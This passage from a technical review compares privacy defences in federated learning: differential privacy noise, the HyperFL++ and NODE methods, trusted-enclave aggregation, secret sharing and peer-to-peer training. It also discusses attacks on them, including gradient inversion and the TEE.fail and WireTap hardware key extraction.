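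To find new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard, Google first used an algorithm that added noise on each phone. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that its guarantee against a server that looked at individual messages was only $\varepsilon = 10$ per device per day. An output could then be up to 22,000 times as likely with one person's data as without it. The algorithm also took weeks to run and often failed in languages with few users. Its replacement adds the noise inside sealed hardware and guarantees $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per device per week, which limits the same ratio to about 3. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

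### The cost in accuracy

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that add noise before the server combines the updates. DP-FedAvg adds the noise to ordinary federated averaging, while CENTAUR and PPSGD also give each client a partly personal model. The table shows test accuracy with 20 clients and $\varepsilon = 4$.

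| Dataset | No noise | DP-FedAvg | CENTAUR | PPSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 72.77% | 35.12% | 68.82% | 71.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.67% | 59.88% | 83.07% | 84.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.02% | 29.12% | 50.85% | 52.17% |
| CINIC-10 | 57.00% | 27.30% | 48.82% | 49.98% |

On simple images, a partly personal model recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to noise. On CIFAR-10, even the best of the three methods lost 18 points, and using 100 clients instead of 20 did not close the gap. The networks were small and trained from scratch, and Guo and colleagues used the three methods as baselines for their own, so better-tuned versions might do somewhat better.

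A second experiment, in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026), looks more encouraging. Noise with a scale of 0.001 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.21% to 87.09%, and a scale of 0.004 lowered it to 85.06%. But the weaker noise barely hindered the strongest attack tested, whose reconstructions had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.94, against 0.99 without noise. The stronger noise reduced this similarity to 0.29.

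### Did SEER survive differential privacy?

Wang and Li write that SEER can bypass differential privacy. Their evidence is a test on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, in which Garov and colleagues clipped each record's gradient to 3 in every layer and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.03 (a noise scale of 0.01).

Garov and colleagues do not report $\varepsilon$ for this test or make clear whether they added the noise to the batch average or to each record's gradient before averaging. The last two columns of the table give a rough $\varepsilon$ for each case, calculated for one layer and one round with $\delta = 0.00001$.

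| Noise scale | Batches from which SEER recovered an image | $\varepsilon$, noise on the average | $\varepsilon$, noise on each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84.0% | about 7 | about 230 |
| 0.007 | 43.5% | about 5 | about 130 |
| 0.01 | 0% | about 3 | about 76 |

SEER therefore still worked under weak noise but failed completely at the strongest level tested, which was weaker than the usual target of $\varepsilon$ near or below 1 for the whole of training. Clipping also helped without any noise. Lowering the clipping limit from 3 to 1 reduced SEER's success from 92.6% to 36.2%, even though the attack corrected for clipping.

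The network in this test also used batch normalisation, so changing one record changes the gradients of the other records in its batch. Clipping then no longer limits one record's total influence, and the usual proof of differential privacy does not hold. The true guarantee was therefore weaker than the one in the table.

Garov and colleagues make the more cautious claim that differential privacy needs too much noise to be practical. This may be true for CIFAR-10, given the losses Guo and colleagues measured. But Garov and colleagues' test measured how well SEER recovered images, not how much the noise reduced accuracy.

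### Two defences from November 2026

Both Guo and colleagues and Ren and Zhang propose alternatives to ordinary noise, and both assume an honest-but-curious coordinator.

Guo and colleagues' system, HyperFL++, gives each client a private list of numbers $v$ and a private final layer. A shared *hypernetwork* turns $v$ into the weights of the client's other layers, and the client sends back only its changes to the hypernetwork. On CIFAR-10, HyperFL++ reduced the structural similarity of reconstructed images from 0.64 to 0.28, while accuracy was usually higher than with ordinary federated averaging. Guo and colleagues argue that the coordinator cannot reconstruct a client's data from these changes because it does not have $v$ or the final layer.

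The update may reveal more than this suggests. In the simplest hypernetwork, a matrix $\varphi$ multiplies $v$, so $\theta = \varphi^{\top} v$. The gradient for row $r$ of the matrix is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi_r} = v_r\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the ordinary gradient that the system is meant to hide. HyperFL++ compresses the matrix and its clients take many local steps, both of which obscure the gradient. However, the privacy test used only one general-purpose inversion attack, which did not use this structure. Guo and colleagues also do not consider that a malicious coordinator could choose hypernetwork weights that make the client's layers leak.

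Ren and Zhang's method, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so a training step still lowers the loss. In its weaker setting, the noise was 4.9 times as large as the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.30%, less than a percentage point below training without a defence, and the strongest attack's similarity score fell from 0.99 to 0.24.

Ren and Zhang also give a proof that NODE matches the differential privacy of ordinary noise as long as no record's gradient is too large compared with the average. This cannot be right as stated, because differential privacy rules out any exact test of guesses about a client's data, and NODE allows one. Its noise must be at right angles to the gradient $g$, so the vector $g'$ that the client sends always satisfies $g' \cdot g = \|g\|^2$. For example, if $g$ is (3, 4) and the noise is (−19.6, 14.7), the client sends $g' = (-16.6,\ 18.7)$,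 and $g' \cdot g$ is 25. A coordinator with a few candidates for the client's data can compute the gradient of each and see which one satisfies this equation.

A coordinator can also doctor the model to concentrate the gradient in a few weights, while NODE spreads its noise over all of them. In a model with a million weights, if one neuron with 3,000 inputs carried the whole gradient, the typical gradient value for that neuron's weights would be nearly four times the noise. Ordinary differential privacy avoids this because it sets the noise for each weight by the clipping limit, however the gradient is distributed.

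### How sealed hardware proves what it runs

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory, so the machine's operator cannot read that memory through software, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

This proof is called *remote attestation*. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it together with the program's public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. A client verifies the signature, checks that the hash matches the program it expects, and encrypts its data with the public key so that only that program can read them.

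Eichner and colleagues designed Google's system around such enclaves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that now trains models for Gboard.

1. A key service, running in a group of enclaves, creates an encryption key.
2. A phone receives the public key, the attestation and an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may process its data.
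3. The phone checks the attestation. It also checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
5. Another enclave asks for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if that enclave is running a program on the list.
6. The program trains the model and releases only results that contain enough noise.

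In the 2024 design, phones could still compute updates. In the production system, phones upload encrypted training data and the enclaves compute the gradients. Google now defines federated learning by the clients' control over their data, not by where training happens.

This design blocks most of the attacks on federated learning, because the coordinator never sees an update. The coordinator can still supply doctored starting weights, but the program clips every contribution and adds noise. Sybil clients do not weaken that noise, because the enclave adds all of it. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's models now train faster and reach better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than under the old system.

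An operator who could restart an enclave from any earlier state could run the same round repeatedly with fresh noise and average the results to reduce the noise. The key service therefore records which results have left the enclave. In Daly and colleagues' example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

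In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) give this job to the clients instead. In each round, a random group of clients checks the enclave's current state, and the enclave completes the sum only if they approve. The operator cannot choose the checkers, so its chance of getting a false state approved is very small, such as one in 100 million. This needs much less trusted code than a group of enclaves that keep one another up to date, but it works only if colluding clients are a small enough share of the population.

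### What a client can verify

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip is running the published key service | Each phone, before it uploads |
| The access policy is in the public log | Each phone, before it uploads |
| The enclave's software matches the published source code | Anyone who rebuilds it |
| The program adds enough noise and releases nothing else | Anyone who can read the code |
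| The log shows everyone the same history | Readers who compare copies, or independent witnesses |
| The phone's own app follows these steps | Experts, with difficulty, if the app is proprietary |
| Nobody has extracted the chip's secret keys | No outsider |

The phone can confirm that the policy is public, but it cannot check whether the Python program adds enough noise. A malicious coordinator could publish a program that leaks data and hope that nobody reads it in time. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a bad policy can fail to protect users, but note that auditors could detect it. The log works mainly as a deterrent, because two or three colluding employees could no longer change the server's code without leaving a permanent public record.

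Reading the code is also a lot of work. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes another enclave-based system, recommends keeping such code as simple as possible. Google's system runs arbitrary Python programs, which are more flexible but harder to audit.

Outside parties must also check the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that a dishonest log operator could otherwise show different histories to different readers without being detected. Even a perfect log is useless if the system does not record every relevant event in it.

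### What TEE.fail and WireTap change

Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks on the hardware, which they said required "a very high degree of sophistication". In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published such an attack that costs less than $1,000.

The attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record everything that passes between them. The memory is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so the researchers could work out secret keys by watching for repetitions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Google's system runs on these two technologies. WireTap, disclosed a few weeks earlier, used a similar device on older DDR4 memory to extract an attestation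 key from Intel SGX, the technology in Takagi and Hasegawa's prototype.

With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that an unprotected computer is a sealed enclave running the published program. The phone's checks would pass, and the attacker could read everything sent to that computer. Researchers demonstrated this with Nvidia's confidential computing, where a program running outside the enclave still passed attestation.

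The attack requires physical access, as SecurityWeek reports in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. That is a serious obstacle for an outside hacker or a rogue engineer who can reach the servers only over a network, but not for a coordinator that owns the data centre. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware or the rest of the platform is sound. When the coordinator is the attacker, the rest of the platform is already compromised, so privacy depends on the hardware alone.

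A fix for current chips seems unlikely. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Google now explicitly qualifies its own claims. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) makes them subject to "known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs", and Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* includes a similar qualification.

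Uploading encrypted training data instead of updates makes a hardware breach more serious, because the attacker would obtain the text that people typed rather than gradients they would still have to invert. The key service eventually deletes its keys, which makes old uploads unreadable unless someone has already copied the keys.

### An enclave against a pseudo-client

Sealed hardware could also stop PCAT, which noise cannot do without ruining the model. If the coordinator's layers ran in an enclave that never revealed their weights, the coordinator would have nothing to train a pseudo-client against.

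The enclave would have to keep the layers sealed even after training, because PCAT still works fairly well against fully trained layers. It would also have to accept activations only from the real client. Otherwise, the coordinator could submit its pseudo-client's activations and learn from the responses.

Google's system is not built for split learning, and this use of an enclave remains untested against PCAT. The company supplying the computing power would also have to accept that it can never read its own half of the model.

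### Dividing an update among servers

Clients can split each update between two servers run by different organisations instead of trusting one chip. If Clinic A's update is −20, it sends a random number, 130, to the first server and −150 to the second, so that the two add up to −20. The other clinics do the same.

| Clinic | True value | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 130 | −150 |
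| B | −120 | −300 | 180 |
| C | −420 | 75 | −495 |
| Total | −560 | −95 | −465 |

Each server publishes only its total, and the two totals add up to −560. One server's share, like a masked value in secure aggregation, reveals nothing about the update. Each client sends its messages once and can then disconnect, which avoids the repairs that pairwise masks need when phones drop out.

If the two servers combine their data, they can recover every update. Clients cannot detect this, because the servers can do it privately without changing any messages. The defence therefore depends on choosing organisations to run the servers that have separate owners and good reasons not to cooperate, such as a hospital association and a privacy charity.

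Sybil clients can isolate clinic A's value in a correct total even when both servers are honest. To prevent this, each server could add the full amount of noise to its own total. One honest server would then be enough to protect clinic A, and if both were honest, the noise in the final sum would be only 41% larger than necessary.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines divided trust with sealed hardware. Phones encrypt their data in a form that the server can add up without decrypting. Small committees of other phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. The server does the addition inside an enclave, but an attacker who broke the hardware would still find only encrypted individual data.

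Google is introducing the system for its SafetyCore service on Android to measure how well safety features work. The system computes sums and does not yet train models. It also depends on honest committee members. A coordinator that broke the hardware might defeat both layers at once if doing so let it fill the committees with sybils.

Sharing sums does not stop PCAT, because split learning has no sum to protect. The servers would instead have to divide the weights of the coordinator's layers between them and run those layers jointly, so that neither could train a pseudo-client alone. This requires constant communication between them, and Guo and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive for large networks.

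### Training without a coordinator

In peer-to-peer learning, clients send their models directly to a few neighbours and average the models they receive. This removes the need for a coordinator, but each neighbour takes over part of the coordinator's role.

After one local step from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5, the clinics' weights are 1, 2 and 3.5. If clinic A sends its 1 to clinic B, B can work out that A's gradient was −2 and its average stay was 2 days. In federated learning with secure aggregation, neither B nor the coordinator would learn this.

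Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2023) found in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that peer-to-peer learning offers no security advantage over federated learning and often leaks more, because any participant can attack its neighbours. An attacker connected to several of a victim's neighbours can also isolate the victim's contribution by subtracting theirs.

A malicious neighbour can take control of the victim's model. Suppose A averages its own weight of 1 with 2 from B and whatever C sends. If C knows the other two numbers and wants A to start the next round at 10, it sends 27, because (1 + 2 + 27)/3 = 10. C could use the same method on a full model to install doctored weights on A.

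Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso conclude that private peer-to-peer learning would require every participant to connect to every other, which removes the practical advantage of the peer-to-peer approach. That many connections would be feasible for three hospitals but not for a million phones.

Removing the coordinator does not stop an attacker from computing in private either. A curious neighbour can send only correct messages, save every model it receives, and use them to train a generator on its own machine, much as the coordinator does in the passive form of mGAN-AI. Split learning cannot remove the coordinator, because the client joins to use someone else's computers.
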